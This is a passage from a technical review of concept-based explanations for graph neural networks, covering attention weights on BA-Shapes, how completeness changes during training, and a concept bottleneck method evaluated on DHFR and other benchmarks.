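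The new design is needed to see which concepts contribute to which. In one drawing for BA-Shapes, a node at the bottom of a house gives attention scores of 0.48 and 0.34 to its neighbours in the house and 0.18 to a neighbour in the base graph. These scores look sensible but have little effect. Because $\gamma$ is only 0.10 in that layer, the difference between 0.48 and 0.18 changes the weight of an edge by just 0.03, and the structure of the graph almost entirely determines the weights. All three neighbours also have the same code, which hides the fact that one of them is not part of a house, just as a mixed k-means cluster would.

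In the mixed version, $\eta$ stayed below 0.5 on most datasets, even though the training objective pulled it towards 0.8. When both are available, the network relies more on the ordinary vectors than on concepts. Only the pure version forces the messages through the concept values, and even there the values are unrounded.

Completeness also depends on training time. On Tree-Cycles, the completeness of the mixed network's first layer rose for about 1,500 epochs and then collapsed, while accuracy continued to improve. Xuanyuan and colleagues saw a similar decline in single neurons, but a fixed vocabulary of descriptions can't be the cause here, because completeness doesn't use descriptions.

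### Concepts chosen in advance

A network can also learn to recognise concepts from a fixed list. In *Revealing Combinatorial Reasoning of GNNs via Graph Concept Bottleneck Layer*, Niu, Sun and colleagues (2026) collect the trees of neighbours around all nodes, much as GraphTrail does, and keep those with the highest information gain, which measures how much a tree's frequency in a graph reduces uncertainty about the class. They train a GNN to predict a score for each tree and a linear layer to predict the class from these scores, so each concept's weight shows the direction and size of its effect. This partly solves the problem of unnamed groups, because every concept has a known structure from the start. In DHFR, a dataset of possible inhibitors of a certain enzyme, two of the most heavily weighted concepts correspond to purine and pteridine rings, which are known to matter for such drugs.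 But different structures can still share a tree, and the network can't discover concepts missing from the list. The basic version was more accurate than the Graph Isomorphism Network it was built on in nine of ten datasets and was 0.9 percentage points behind on PROTEINS. However, replacing the selected trees with random ones lowered the accuracy of a more elaborate version by only 0.1 to 1.1 points on four datasets, so good predictions are weak evidence that the chosen concepts are the right ones. Niu and colleagues also changed the weights of the two ring concepts by hand, which fixed 15 errors in DHFR and caused 8 new ones, raising accuracy from 86.1% to 87.0%. They designed the changes for molecules that the model had misclassified, so the gain may not carry over to new molecules.
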